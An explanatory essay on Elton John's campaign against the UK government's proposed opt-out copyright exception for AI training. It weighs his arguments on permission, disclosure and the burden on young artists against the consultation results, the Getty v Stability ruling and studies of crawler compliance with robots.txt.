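# Elton John's case against the UK text-and-data-mining opt-out for AI training

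## The government's proposal and Elton John's campaign against it

Companies train generative AI, software that produces text, pictures or music on request, on vast collections of existing work, much of it under copyright. On 17 December 2024 the UK government opened a consultation on whether the law should let them do this without permission. Ministers favoured a rule that would allow AI developers to use any work they could lawfully access unless its rights holder had opted out. The rights holder is whoever owns the copyright, which is sometimes the artist but often a record label or publisher. Elton John, the British singer and songwriter, became one of the plan's best-known opponents. Through 2025 he argued against it in a newspaper, on television and around an awards ceremony, and he signed three open letters. In March 2026 the government withdrew its preference for the opt-out without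 choosing an alternative.

### What training copies and what the law allows

Training a model starts with copying. The developer collects files, usually with a crawler (a program that visits web pages and downloads their contents), and stores them. Training software then adjusts the numbers inside the model until the model can predict the patterns in the files. *Copyright and AI* (2024), the government's consultation paper from the Intellectual Property Office, says an image generator may need billions of captioned pictures. Officials class the process as text and data mining (TDM), the automated analysis of large amounts of text, sound, images or data. The term also covers work unrelated to generative AI, such as searching thousands of medical papers for signs of a drug's side effects.

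UK copyright law gives rights holders control over copying of their work. It protects the way a work expresses something, but anyone can use the facts in it. A songwriter can listen to a record and learn from it without permission. A developer who downloads the same record to train a model makes a copy, and needs the owner's permission unless a copyright exception applies. Exceptions allow particular uses without permission, such as reasonable quotation.

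UK law already has a narrow exception for TDM. Section 29A of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 lets a person with lawful access to a work copy it for computational analysis, but the sole purpose must be non-commercial research. The researcher must acknowledge the source where practicable, and may not pass on the copy or use it for anything else without the owner's consent. The exception covers a university linguist who counts word patterns in novels, but not a company that trains a music generator for sale.

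Developers and rights holders still disagree about how this applies to AI training. Some developers argue that existing exceptions cover their training in the UK. Others train in countries with looser rules and say that UK law does not apply to them, since copyright law applies where the copying takes place. The government thought the stalemate was bad for both sides because artists went unpaid and UK firms too small to train overseas carried the legal risk.

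### The four options

The consultation set out four ways forward.

- Option 0 would leave the law alone. Officials expected this to prolong the dispute, with rights holders struggling to enforce their rights and AI firms unsure of theirs.
- Option 1 would require an express licence for every copyright work that a developer uses in training, a rule known as opt-in licensing. Firms serving UK customers could not escape it by training in another country. The government feared that developers would invest elsewhere and keep some of their most capable models out of the UK.
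- Option 2 would permit TDM for any purpose, without permission and with few or no restrictions. Singapore has a broad exception of this type. Officials conceded that it would leave rights holders with neither control nor payment.
- Option 3 would create an exception too, but rights holders could opt out of it, and transparency measures would accompany it. This was the government's preference.

Option 3 would create a copyright exception allowing TDM for any purpose, including commercial ones, if the developer had lawful access to the work. Lawful access would include anything openly available on the internet and subscription material the developer had paid for. Rights holders could opt out by reserving their rights, in machine-readable form for works online, and developers would then need a licence to use those works. Developers would also have to be more open about the sources of their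 training material. The European Union passed a similar law in 2019, though the Intellectual Property Office admitted that it was unclear how far the EU rule had led to more licensing.

The lawful-access condition would not protect musicians whose songs are on the open web, so their protection would depend entirely on reserving their rights.

The government seems to have recognised this, because officials wrote that effective ways to reserve rights and robust transparency were so basic to the scheme that "we would not introduce an exception without them". They also acknowledged that the opt-out tools then available had significant technical limitations and that no law obliged AI firms to offer any. Option 3 was therefore conditional, although John and his fellow campaigners tended to describe it as unconditional.

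### The consultation and the Data Bill

Ministers introduced the wide-ranging Data (Use and Access) Bill to Parliament in October 2024, before the consultation opened. The bill contained no exception for AI training. Option 3 appeared only in the consultation paper, but accounts of the campaign often confuse the consultation with the bill.

The dispute centred on the Bill because it was the legislation available at the time. Baroness Kidron, a film-maker who sits in the House of Lords, led a series of amendments that would have made AI developers disclose their use of copyright works. The Commons repeatedly rejected versions of these amendments that peers had passed, in what *AI and Copyright*, a briefing by the law firm Wiggin, calls a drawn-out "ping-pong". The two Houses eventually agreed on a much smaller measure. Sections 135 and 136 of the Act require the government to publish an economic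 impact assessment and a report on the use of copyright works in AI development, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress* (2025). Both had to consider all four options. The Bill became law in June 2025 without requiring developers to disclose their use of copyright works.

When MPs rejected the Lords' amendment in mid-May 2025, they refused a disclosure duty but did not approve the opt-out, and the law on copying did not change. The BBC's *Elton John brands government 'absolute losers' over AI copyright plans*, from the same week, blurs the two issues by describing the amendment as a transparency requirement meant to ensure that copyright holders "have to give permission". Disclosure would have helped rights holders find out about copying, but existing law already required their permission, and the consultation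 had put that requirement in doubt.

### John's statements in 2025

John first spoke out against the plans in the *Sunday Times* on 26 January 2025. He told the paper that they would give big technology companies "free and easy access to artists' work" to create competing music, and would further reduce young artists' earnings. On the same day Paul McCartney made a similar case to the BBC presenter Laura Kuenssberg. LBC's *Elton John warns AI plans would 'threaten' artist earnings* (2025) makes clear that this interview was McCartney's, though some outlets have credited it to John. A government spokesman replied that ministers would not act until they were "absolutely confident" that they could give artists control and transparency and AI firms suitable access to data.

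On 25 February, the day the consultation closed, *The Times* printed a letter from 34 signatories, including John and McCartney. The Beatles Bible's *Paul McCartney co-signs letter demanding creative copyright against AI* reproduces it in full. The signatories called the proposal a "wholesale giveaway of rights and income" to Big Tech and urged the government to accept the Kidron amendments. They wrote of exempting Silicon Valley from copyright but did not mention that rights holders could opt out. The omission matters even if an opt-out would be worth little in practice, as many of them believed.

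John also signed a letter from more than 400 creators to the prime minister, Keir Starmer, which became public on 10 May, two days before a Lords vote on the Data Bill. The signatories warned of "years of copyright theft", a phrase quoted in Bloomberg's *Elton John, Dua Lipa Urge UK to Rethink AI Copyright Plans* (2025).

John's own interview with Kuenssberg, on 18 May, was by far his angriest contribution. Peers had just backed the disclosure amendment by a majority of 147, and MPs had then removed it. He called the government "absolute losers", said he felt "incredibly betrayed", and described the use of artists' work without payment as theft. He said he would be ready to take ministers to court if they did not change their plans. A government spokesperson replied that the government would not consider changing copyright law unless "completely satisfied" that the change worked for creators,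 and pointed to the report and impact assessment it had already offered.

By 4 June, when John received an award from the music magazine *Billboard*, the Lords had defeated the government on the issue for a fifth time. In an Instagram statement that evening, he asked ministers to put transparency into the Bill and said that the administration of copyright must be transparent and "must have an artist's full permission". His tone was more conciliatory than in May. He wrote, "We are not anti AI," and, according to RTÉ's *Elton John says 'we will not back down' in awards speech*, said that he wanted to work with the government.

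The last of the three letters came in September, shortly before President Trump's state visit. More than 70 creators and organisations, including John, asked Starmer to justify the government's failure to enforce their rights, this time citing human rights law. Music Week's *UK stars & creative organisations call on PM to protect copyright* also quoted John separately. He repeated his two principles and said that "what is being waved through" left artists' life work open to theft. That phrase is hard to match to any measure, because the Data Act had passed three months earlier with no exception in it and the government had not yet decided what to do about the consultation.

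### What became of the plan

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published the first results on 15 December 2025. Just over 11,500 people and organisations had replied. Of the 10,112 who used the online survey, 88% backed Option 1 (compulsory licensing) and 7% backed Option 0 (no change). Another 3% backed Option 3, the government's choice, and 0.5% backed Option 2. The remaining 1.5% gave no preference.

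More than 3,000 of the replies followed templates that interested organisations had written and circulated, but these do not explain the result. Even if all of them came through the online survey and supported Option 1, removing them would leave Option 1 with over 80% of the remaining responses and raise Option 3 to between 4% and 5%. The larger problem is that respondents chose whether to take part, and individual creators and creative businesses did so in far greater numbers than anyone else. Most respondents from the technology sector preferred Option 3 or Option 2. The survey is therefore poor evidence of public opinion, though it is good evidence of what the creative industries thought.

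On 18 March 2026 the government dropped its preference for Option 3. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave three reasons: the strength of feeling in the consultation, gaps in the evidence, and the speed at which AI and the law abroad were changing. Officials doubted, for instance, whether reform would bring much AI investment to the UK. They also noted that some in the AI and research sectors had found Option 3 too restrictive to make the country competitive. Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, announced in a written statement, *Copyright and AI Progress* (UK Parliament, 2026), that the government "no longer has a preferred option".

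This was a limited retreat. Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI* noted that ministers had not ruled out a later exception and were still considering narrower ones for research or public-interest uses. Ed Newton-Rex, a prominent commentator on AI and copyright, called the announcement a delay. Antony Walker of the trade association TechUK was also dissatisfied, and warned against leaving the matter unresolved while the UK's competitors moved ahead. John had threatened legal action if ministers kept to their plans, so the withdrawal removed most of what he would have challenged.

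Kendall had promised a summer consultation on digital replicas (AI imitations of a person's voice or likeness), a taskforce on labelling AI-generated content, a review of how creators can control their work online, and a working group for independent creators. By July, a new government under Andy Burnham was facing questions in the Lords about the break-up of the science and technology department (Saran, 2026, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*). Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights*, which gathered more than 10,000 signatures, asked for a legal duty to disclose training data. The government's reply of 27 August only repeated the commitment to a review.

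Caroline Dinenage, the Conservative MP who chairs the Commons culture committee, wrote to the creative industries minister in October. In her letter, the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), she asked six questions, starting with which part of government is now responsible for AI and copyright. She also asked when the consultation on digital replicas would begin, now that summer had passed, and when the review of creators' controls would be published. She requested answers by 30 October. No reply appears to be public.

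### Australia

By then John also had the Australian government to address. It had ruled out a TDM exception in October 2025, but a year later leaked slides showed officials considering an opt-out model. On 19 October, the News Media Alliance (2026), a publishers' trade body, and other rights holders' groups sent a letter of protest to the prime minister, Anthony Albanese. They objected in particular to reported plans to shield AI developers from copyright claims in return for paying into a fund or signing a set number of licensing deals. They argued that either plan would amount to a broad TDM exception.

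In a recorded message for the Aria music awards in Sydney on 18 November 2026, John told the Australian government, "Don't let AI use any Australian artist's work without full permission." He had used much the same words in Britain. *Elton John urges Australia to protect artists from AI* (Stan, 2026) relays the *Guardian*'s account of the evening and notes that *Guardian Australia* backs Not AI's To Take, the campaign John was endorsing. The AI company Anthropic has proposed an opt-out model for Australia. A spokesperson for the attorney-general, Michelle Rowland, said that any changes would give creators control and fair pay. Observers expect legislation in late 2026 or early 2027.

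### How much was his doing

Britain dropped the opt-out after John and McCartney campaigned against it, but the evidence that ministers dropped it because of them is much weaker. The Australian debate has revived the idea that the two defeated the plan. The headline of the International Business Times UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026), for example, says the UK dropped it "after" they fought it.

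It is hard to credit John with the government's shift, partly because of the timing. Computer Weekly reports that sources close to Peter Kyle, Kendall's predecessor as technology secretary, said as early as May 2025 that the opt-out was only one of several options. Ministers were thus already edging away from it in the month of the "absolute losers" interview, well before the September letter. If any of John's statements helped to move them, those from January and February are more likely to have done so. But they coincided with a consultation in which almost nobody outside the technology sector supported the plan, and no one can now separate the effect of his statements from that of several thousand replies.

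John was not acting alone. The National Law Review credits a "well-coordinated campaign" by high-profile rights holders, and the template replies are a sign of how organised it was. In *If authors can’t make a living, we will all be poorer* (2026), an interview with the writers' royalty society ALCS, Dinenage stressed that the concern extended far beyond "star name critics" such as John and McCartney. Kendall's statement credits no individual and refers only to rejection by the creative industries.

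John's influence is easiest to trace through the House of Lords. Peers held out for so long that the government accepted a legal duty to report on all four options by March 2026, and officials gave up on Option 3 in that report. John had loudly supported the peers and thanked Kidron by name, and he plausibly made the plan more embarrassing to defend. But Parliament did not pass the disclosure duty he had asked for.

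## Permission and disclosure as conditions for using an artist's work

John's case rests on two principles: the administration of copyright must be transparent, and it must have the artist's full permission. He stated them in June 2025 and repeated them almost word for word in September. He called them the bedrock of his industry and wanted both written into the Data Bill. In the June statement, which RTÉ printed at length, he said that he and his fellow campaigners were not against AI, big tech or Labour, and that they wanted a settlement that let artists keep control of their work.

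### The argument from consent

John never set out his reasoning step by step, but it is easy to reconstruct: a song belongs to the person who made it, so anyone who uses it without prior agreement takes something that is not theirs. A songwriter who has said nothing has not agreed, so the law should require opt-in licensing. UK Music, the industry's umbrella body, similarly told the consultation that consent "must be obtained, never assumed".

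The choice between an opt-in and an opt-out matters most when a songwriter posts a song on her own website and does nothing more. Under an opt-in, a developer who wants the song has to find her and ask; otherwise it stays out of the training data. Under an opt-out, he may download the song and train on it without paying her, and she may never find out. If she reserves the song, the two rules give her much the same choice. Option 3, the opt-out proposal, allowed for paid licensing, since a developer would still have needed a licence for any song she had reserved.

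How much this matters depends on how well the opt-out works. According to the UK government's March 2026 report, several companies that build foundation models (general-purpose models that others adapt to particular tasks) thought an easy opt-out would leave the exception with little practical effect. Sony Music said that without a functional opt-out, Option 3 would be the same as Option 2, the broad exception. Both could be right. The plan worked as a compromise only if many rights holders did not mind the use of their work, or if the opt-out was good enough to seem credible but flawed enough that many people failed to use it.

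The weakest step in John's argument is the claim that an opt-out treats silence as consent. A copyright exception removes the need for consent, which is why a critic may quote a few lines of a lyric even if the songwriter objects. So John has to show that the law should require consent for training, not just that silent songwriters haven't given it. There is a decent case that it should. A quotation usually takes a small part of a work and rarely replaces it, whereas a developer copies whole songs, and the resulting model may produce music that competes with them.

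Permission is also separate from payment, though John often conflates the two. In December 2025 an Indian government department proposed a compulsory blanket licence. Under it, AI developers could train on any work they had lawfully accessed and would have to pay, but rights holders could not refuse. This scheme would address the complaint that artists go unpaid but violate John's second principle.

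### "Theft"

In his May interview with the BBC, John said that ministers would be "committing theft, thievery on a high scale" if they let AI firms use artists' work without paying. His accusation was conditional and aimed at the government, not the AI companies. Holton, in the Reuters report *'Criminal': Elton John condemns UK's AI copyright plans*, drops the condition and says he accused ministers of theft for making the proposal. John used "criminal" even more loosely, to describe a feeling more than an offence. The BBC quotes him as saying "It's criminal, in that I feel incredibly betrayed".

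The charge of theft fails if taken literally, because a person who copies a song leaves the owner in possession of it. Under the Theft Act 1968, a thief must dishonestly appropriate someone's property and intend to deprive them of it permanently. Copyright infringement is mostly a civil matter, in which the owner sues for compensation or a court order. Under section 107 of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, it becomes a crime mainly when someone makes infringing copies for sale or hire, or deals in them commercially, and knows or has reason to believe that they infringe. A developer who copies songs to train a model and then sells access to the model does not obviously fit that description. If Parliament created an exception for text and data mining, the copying it permitted would not infringe copyright.

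John's word "theft" still has a moral sense. Parliament can authorise an unjust taking, and people who call a tax theft generally know that it is legal. But the moral charge depends on the argument about consent and adds nothing to it.

### The artist and the rights holder

John asks for the artist's permission, but copyright law requires permission from the rights holder, who in pop music is often someone else. A song's composition and lyric may have different owners. Whoever produced a recording, typically a record label, has a separate right in it, and the performers have their own rights, which they commonly sign over by contract. A label could therefore license the recording to an AI company and satisfy an opt-in rule even if the singer objected. The company would also need a licence for the composition, but a music publisher often controls that. Artists cannot sell their moral rights,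 such as the right to object to derogatory treatment of their work, but they can waive them, and many contracts include a waiver.

Opt-in licensing would therefore fulfil John's second principle only for artists who own their rights or have a contractual veto. To extend it to everyone else, Parliament would have to regulate contracts between artists and companies, which none of the four options did. John's side may have said little about this issue because the campaign was so broad. The signatories of the September letter included the trade bodies for record labels and music publishers as well as the Featured Artists Coalition, which represents performers.

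Where several people own rights in a song, an opt-in gives each of them more power, because the developer needs them all to agree. Some respondents to the consultation warned that under an opt-out, nobody would know whether developers could use a song if one collaborator had reserved their rights and the others had not.

### Why permission depends on disclosure

A songwriter cannot refuse permission, charge a fee or sue if she does not know that a company has copied her song. Existing law already required most of the permission John wanted, at least for copying in the UK, so the 2025 dispute in Parliament centred on his other principle, transparency.

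The evidence suggests that most artists do not know whether AI developers have used their work. The UK government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the impact assessment that accompanied the March report, cites a survey by a collecting society for artists in which only 22% of respondents said that AI developers had used their work for training, and 63% were unsure. It also cites a report by the Independent Society of Musicians in which 99% of the creators surveyed said that someone had scraped their work without consent. Few creators have any way to check, and although the two groups may differ, a gap that large suggests that many of the answers are guesses.

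The Kidron amendments would have committed the government to introducing transparency requirements, so that copyright holders could see who had used their work and when. Peers passed one version in May by a majority of 147, but MPs rejected it, and ministers said they had to work through the consultation responses first. The government did not give way on the main point even after its fifth defeat in the Lords, on 4 June. The Data Act required a report that covered developers' disclosure of the copyright works they use, but it did not require developers to disclose anything.

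AI companies' main objection to disclosure was that they could not list every work. In their consultation responses, they pointed out that one file may contain several works with different owners, that much online material has no reliable label showing who made it, and that developers discard some of what they collect. The Startup Coalition, which represents young technology firms, said that automated lists would be inaccurate and that its members could not afford to check them by hand. Others worried about trade secrets. Many in the creative industries replied that AI firms must already know what they have trained on and need only keep a record of it.

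Most of the uses that John and Kidron had in mind for disclosure do not require developers to identify every owner of every work, which the companies rightly say would be very hard. Some respondents proposed that developers publish a list of datasets and other sources, and answer questions about individual works when rights holders ask. A developer with decent records could check whether it had downloaded a particular page without knowing who owned everything on it. It would be harder to find copies of a song that other people had uploaded elsewhere under the wrong title. Hugging Face, which hosts datasets and models for other developers, told the government that proper documentation was not an undue burden with the right tools.

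The EU and California require less disclosure than the campaigners wanted. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training material, naming the main public datasets and the crawlers they used. California has required a "high-level summary" of datasets since January 2026. Developers who sell in those markets must comply wherever they are based, so British musicians will learn something from the summaries. But songwriters would not learn under either law whether a company had used a particular song. In March the UK government proposed to monitor how these rules work and develop best practice with industry, and left legislation for later.

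### The human rights argument

By September the Data Act was law, and the signatories of the letter to Starmer changed their argument. They asked why the government would take no steps to make existing copyright law enforceable, and argued that its inaction breached creators' human rights. They said explicitly that they were not asking Starmer to explain the consultation or the preferred option. Complete Music Update's *Open letter from UK creators to Prime Minister Keir Starmer on AI* (2025) gives the full text.

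They relied on three treaties. Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (1966) gives authors a right to protection of their "moral and material interests" in what they create. The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, provides that authors' enjoyment and exercise of their rights "shall not be subject to any formality". The European Convention on Human Rights protects the peaceful enjoyment of possessions.

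The argument is weaker in court than in writing. The UK has ratified the Covenant and the Berne Convention, but British courts cannot directly enforce either. They can enforce the right to property through the Human Rights Act 1998, but that right allows the state to interfere in the public interest under conditions laid down by law. The signatories overstated their case when they called the removal of the Kidron amendments a "clear breach" of creators' rights, because MPs declined to add a new means of enforcing copyright but left the existing ones in place. A better argument is that a right is worth little if its owner cannot practically enforce it, and that the state has some duty to provide a remedy. It is uncertain how far that duty extends to disclosure by private companies.

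John's demand for the artist's permission also fits the Covenant better than it fits the right to property. The Covenant protects the author's interests, whereas the right to property protects the owner, so a record label can rely on it as readily as a singer can.

The Berne Convention's rule against formalities also bears on the opt-out. A formality is a step, such as registration, that an author must take to obtain or use a right. If a songwriter has to attach a machine-readable notice to her song to stop companies from copying it, that looks like a formality. Defenders of an opt-out can answer that her copyright still arises automatically and covers every other use, and that the notice only limits the reach of an exception. The treaty itself lets countries allow the press to reproduce certain newspaper articles on current affairs unless the author has expressly reserved the right. One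 can read that provision as proof that reservations are acceptable, or as a special case that would have been unnecessary if they were generally allowed.

The Berne Convention's ban on formalities is of limited help to British signatories because it protects authors only in countries other than the one where their work originates. The United States, for instance, requires owners of American works to register them before suing, but does not require this for foreign works. Berne would therefore not stop the UK from imposing a formality on British songs. In practice, Option 3 would have applied to everyone's work, so the question of whether it breached the ban would have arisen through foreign authors.

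An opt-out is probably not a forbidden formality, though this is uncertain until a court decides. Opponents have a stronger treaty argument in the "three-step test", which limits exceptions to certain special cases that do not conflict with normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably prejudice the rights holder's legitimate interests. The British Copyright Council argued that Options 2 and 3 failed every step. An exception for mining by anyone for any purpose is hard to call a special case, and as training licences become more common, it becomes more plausible that selling them is part of a song's normal exploitation. However, the EU has had a similar exception since 2019, and its member states belong to the same treaties.

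### Training abroad and the Getty case

To show that ministers knew about the copying, the September letter also quoted a government statement that AI models had already absorbed much content, "usually from other territories". The last phrase is awkward for the signatories, because if a company downloads a British song in California and trains on it there, an American court decides under American law whether that was legal. Many developers argue that the US doctrine of "fair use" permits it. The impact assessment identified no frontier foundation model training in UK data centres. The Startup Coalition concluded that companies would train on British work whether or not its owners had opted out.

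*Getty Images v Stability AI* illustrates the most serious practical objection to John's position. Getty, a picture agency, sued Stability AI in London, alleging that the company had trained its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on millions of Getty's photographs. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* records that by trial Getty accepted there was no evidence of training in the UK and dropped that part of its claim. Getty also dropped its claim about the pictures the model produced, after Stability blocked the relevant prompts.

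Getty's remaining copyright claim was an attempt to get round the problem of location, as Lewis Silkin's *A mark of progress* (2025) explains. UK law forbids importing or dealing in an "infringing copy" if the person doing so knows or has reason to believe that it is one. An article made abroad counts as an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that the trained model was such an article. On 4 November 2025 Mrs Justice Joanna Smith agreed that an intangible thing such as a model could be an article, but held that this one was not an infringing copy. Clark's *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025) quotes her finding that the model "does not store or reproduce any copyright works".

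The judge did not decide whether AI training in the UK infringes copyright. Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings* reports that she had wording added to her order to make this clear. Nick Eziefula, a lawyer quoted in Complete Music Update's *Judgement in Getty's UK lawsuit against Stability underscores growing gap*, regarded the question as one of the central issues left open.

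Getty took the ruling to the Court of Appeal in 2026, and no judgment appears to have been published yet. The outcome will not settle everything (Pinsent Masons, *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*). If Getty wins, companies could face claims for bringing unlicensed models into the UK. But Taylor Wessing (2026) point out that users import a model only when they download it. A company that hosts the model abroad and lets British customers use it through a website would presumably still avoid these claims.

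For now, a developer who downloads songs in the UK to train or adapt a commercial model generally needs permission. UK law does not require permission if the developer does this abroad, and the developer may then offer the finished model in the UK unless it contains copies of the songs. Anyone whose model produces a substantial part of a protected song may be liable for that output. Getty's case also supports John's argument for disclosure. Few musicians could afford the millions of pounds that Getty, in a statement carried by Press Gazette, said it had spent pursuing a single company. Getty blamed the lack of transparency rules.

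### Whether learning is taking

The High Court's reasoning gives some support to the view that training takes nothing from artists. Creative Bloq's *Is the Getty vs Stability AI ruling the final blow to artists?* quotes expert evidence from the judgment that models like Stable Diffusion "learn the statistics of patterns" instead of storing pictures. Google described its technology to the government in similar terms. Songwriters don't need permission to learn from other people's records, and on this view John is claiming control over something he never owned.

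The argument is stronger for the finished model than for the process of making it, because the developer has copied the songs whether or not the model retains them. Models do retain some works. When the German music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI, a Munich court found that a model had memorised song lyrics because it could reproduce them.

John answers the comparison between AI training and human learning by saying that a machine "doesn't have a soul". That may be a reason to prefer human music, but it does not show that AI training takes anything from anyone. The scale of the copying would be a stronger argument. A young songwriter who learns from a thousand records becomes one more competitor, whereas a company that copies millions can sell an almost unlimited supply of songs.

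### A licence for every work

Opt-in licensing would not cover AI training done abroad unless Parliament made it a condition of access to the British market, as Option 1 proposed. That condition would make John's principle effective but also expensive.

A foundation model may need billions of items, too many to negotiate for individually. Collective licences, under which a single body acts for many rights holders, would help with music, where such bodies already exist. They would help much less with the photographs, forum posts and personal web pages that make up a large part of general training data, because their owners may be impossible to find. AI developers have said that they could not train leading models without copyright works. That may well be true, but they might still be able to pay for some of those works. The impact assessment puts worldwide revenue from AI training datasets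 at £2.2 billion, about 1% of global AI investment in 2024. This figure is low partly because developers take so much material without paying, so although supporters of licensing can cite it as a sign that developers could pay more, it is a poor guide to what full licensing would cost.

Officials feared that companies would keep their models out of the UK. If companies did that, or released models late and with features missing, ordinary users and UK startups that build on foreign models would suffer. The risk is real, but the government did not estimate its likelihood or economic cost, and developers have an obvious interest in making it sound large. Some would surely pay for access to a rich country of nearly 70 million people. In March the government declined to change copyright law for models developed abroad, and said it would wait to see what the courts and other countries did.

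The government is still considering a narrower exception for scientific research. Officials suggested that they could word it so that nobody could rely on it to copy music for a model that generates competing songs. That would remove most of the danger John described but still let some people use an artist's work without asking. His second principle, read literally, would require him to oppose the exception, even though a model that searches old recordings for early signs of a voice disorder takes no work away from a singer.

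## Why an opt-out would burden young artists

John made two claims about young artists in 2025 and tended to combine them. Cyber Daily's *'Betrayed': Elton John condemns UK's plan to weaken copyright law* quotes his complaint in May that they "haven't got the resources to keep checking or fight big tech". In January he had worried that competing AI music would "dilute" their earnings, LBC reported. A simple and reliable opt-out would ease only the burden of checking and enforcement, because a songwriter who keeps her songs out of a model still has to compete with the music it generates.

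John also said the words "like me can afford it" in the May interview, but the BBC's text makes clear that he was mimicking ministers rather than giving his own view. He thought they had dismissed the Lords' vote because "the old people" could look after themselves. The contrast between stars and beginners still holds, because a beginner has to do the checking that a star can leave to managers and lawyers.

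### Three ways to opt out

The most common tool is robots.txt, a plain text file at the top level of a website. It lists crawlers by name and sets out which parts of the site each may visit. Crawlers that comply stay out of the parts closed to them, but the file has no effect on copies of a song on other sites. The site's owner also has to know the crawlers' names. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) lists 24 connected with AI, and new ones keep appearing.

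Small sites also worry that refusing AI training will remove them from search engines. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a replacement standard, cites the view of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, that they must either allow training or lose visibility. This overstates the problem with Google and Apple, which let a site refuse AI training under a separate name and stay in their search results. But the owner has to know about the separate name, and blocking the wrong one can reduce the site's visibility.

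Metadata, the information stored inside a file, suits music better in principle. A songwriter could add a text-and-data-mining opt-out to each recording, and it would travel with the file. But platforms often strip metadata when someone uploads a file, and music companies told the government's consultation that it is also lost when a user dubs a song into a video.

She could also notify AI companies directly or enter her songs in a register that they check. According to the UK government's March 2026 report, this can cover songs that are already in a training dataset, even if their metadata has been changed or removed. However, some companies want a separate notice for each work, and a central register only helps if every company uses it. The European Commission is still studying whether such a register is feasible. Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Yes, But Not Always.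 Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* that no opt-out helps much with a model that has already learned from a song.

### A songwriter with a dozen songs

A hypothetical unsigned songwriter has a dozen songs on a streaming service and a video site, and a small website of her own.

She first checks whether her website's hosting company lets her edit robots.txt. She can't edit that file on streaming and video services, so she depends on the platforms, which may help her. YouTube's terms, for example, restrict AI training by other companies. Many rights holders also argue that paying to listen to music does not give anyone lawful access to mine it. If they are right, songs on subscription services would fall outside the exception.

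Next she adds a notice to all 12 recordings and uploads them again, without knowing whether the notices will survive. If ten AI companies each require a form for every song, she then has 120 forms to fill in, and more whenever she releases a song or a new company appears. Meanwhile, a fan has posted a clip from a concert, and a lyrics site has copied her words. Hutiri and colleagues think it is impossible to opt out every copy of a work, or to opt out of every AI system.

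How much of this the songwriter would have to do depended on whether one opt-out would cover every copy of a work, which the government never settled. Rights holders wanted a single entry in a register to cover them all. She might then finish in an afternoon, and AI companies would have to match the entry to the files they collected. OpenAI warned that this would mean rechecking its data before each training run. Most AI developers wanted to honour only the opt-out signals they found where they collected a file. That would leave the matching to the songwriter, who would never finish because she has no way to mark copies she does not control.

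### Who uses the tools

Few artists seem to use the existing tools for keeping out AI crawlers. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 visual artists, most of them professionals, and 59% had never heard of robots.txt. Over 97% said they would want some way to block AI crawlers. Of the 38 who knew about robots.txt and had their own websites, 27 had not used it, most often because they didn't know how. The researchers recruited people through artists' networks, where opposition to AI is probably strong, so the survey may overstate demand for blocking. The recruitment method is less likely to explain the low awareness, since people in those networks should be better informed than most.

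The researchers then checked more than 1,100 professional artists' websites to see what the artists had done. Most used hosting services that didn't let them edit robots.txt. Squarespace offered a single button to refuse AI crawlers, and 17% of the artists there had used it. None of those on the paid version of Wix, which allowed full editing, had changed the file. There seems to be no comparable study of musicians, but if anything they have less control, because more of their work is on other companies' platforms.

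The European Union already has an opt-out exception, so its websites give some idea of what Option 3 would have produced. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, checked 3.4 million sites in five EU countries and found that between 0.70% (Germany) and 3.82% (the Czech Republic) opted out. These low rates prove little on their own, since some sites, such as a plumber's, may have nothing worth reserving. But when a hosting company or shop platform opted its customers out automatically, 60% to 95% of its sites stayed opted out, while at most 2.1% of owners opted out when they had to switch the setting on themselves. Most people evidently keep the setting they are given, so most songs will fall under the rule that applies when nobody acts.

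Large publishers are more likely to reserve their rights. Lawenda cites an earlier audit of AI training datasets, which found restrictions on 26.5% of the 2,000 sites that supplied the most text, but on only 3.4% of a random sample. This supports John's first claim better than anything he said himself, because it shows that under an opt-out, organisations with technical staff reserve their rights and most small ones do not.

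### Whether crawlers obey

Opting out is worth the effort only if companies respect it. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a busy university website by changing its robots.txt file every two weeks. Across all types of bot, average compliance was 62% when the file set a 30-second wait between pages, and 26% when it banned most bots from the whole site. OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot obeyed the ban completely, but Bytespider, from TikTok's owner ByteDance, almost entirely ignored it.

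Liu and colleagues got similar results when they set up two websites and waited six months. Seven of the nine AI crawlers that visited obeyed the file, while Bytespider read it and crawled the sites anyway. The two teams' results differed for Apple's crawler, which obeyed the file in Liu's test but mostly ignored the ban in Kim's.

These results are better than many artists expect. A songwriter who bans the best-known American companies from her own website can be fairly confident that their declared crawlers will stay away. She has less protection against bots that hide their identity, and Kim and colleagues found signs that some of these bots pretend to be crawlers with wider access. Neither team tested whether developers respect metadata or registers, which matter more to a musician whose songs mostly appear on other people's sites.

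### The cost to small firms and individuals

Officials came to accept much of John's first claim. In its impact assessment, the UK government said Option 3 would have the highest compliance costs for rights holders, and it expected those costs to affect small firms and individuals most. Rights holders would have to learn the system, set up their reservations, keep them up to date and look for breaches. Even those who decided not to opt out would spend time finding out what the choice meant.

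93% of creative businesses have fewer than ten staff, and 77.8% have a turnover below £250,000, compared with 65.3% of all UK businesses. Those figures include software firms, which may find it easy to opt out using robots.txt. Officials ranked Option 3 as the most expensive for rights holders but did not estimate the cost.

The government had made good tools a precondition of Option 3, so the failings of existing ones were a reason to delay it rather than reject it. But in March 2026 officials conceded that the tools still did not meet all rights holders' needs. The Internet Engineering Task Force, an international standards body, has been working on a version of robots.txt that would separate AI training from ordinary search, but its members still disagreed on key issues at the time.

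A songwriter who wants to keep foreign AI companies away from her music already has to do much of this work, because they can train abroad regardless of what UK law permits. A single signal that every company recognised could save her time. The impact assessment allows for this, but also for the possibility that she pays to set up and monitor a reservation that has little practical effect.

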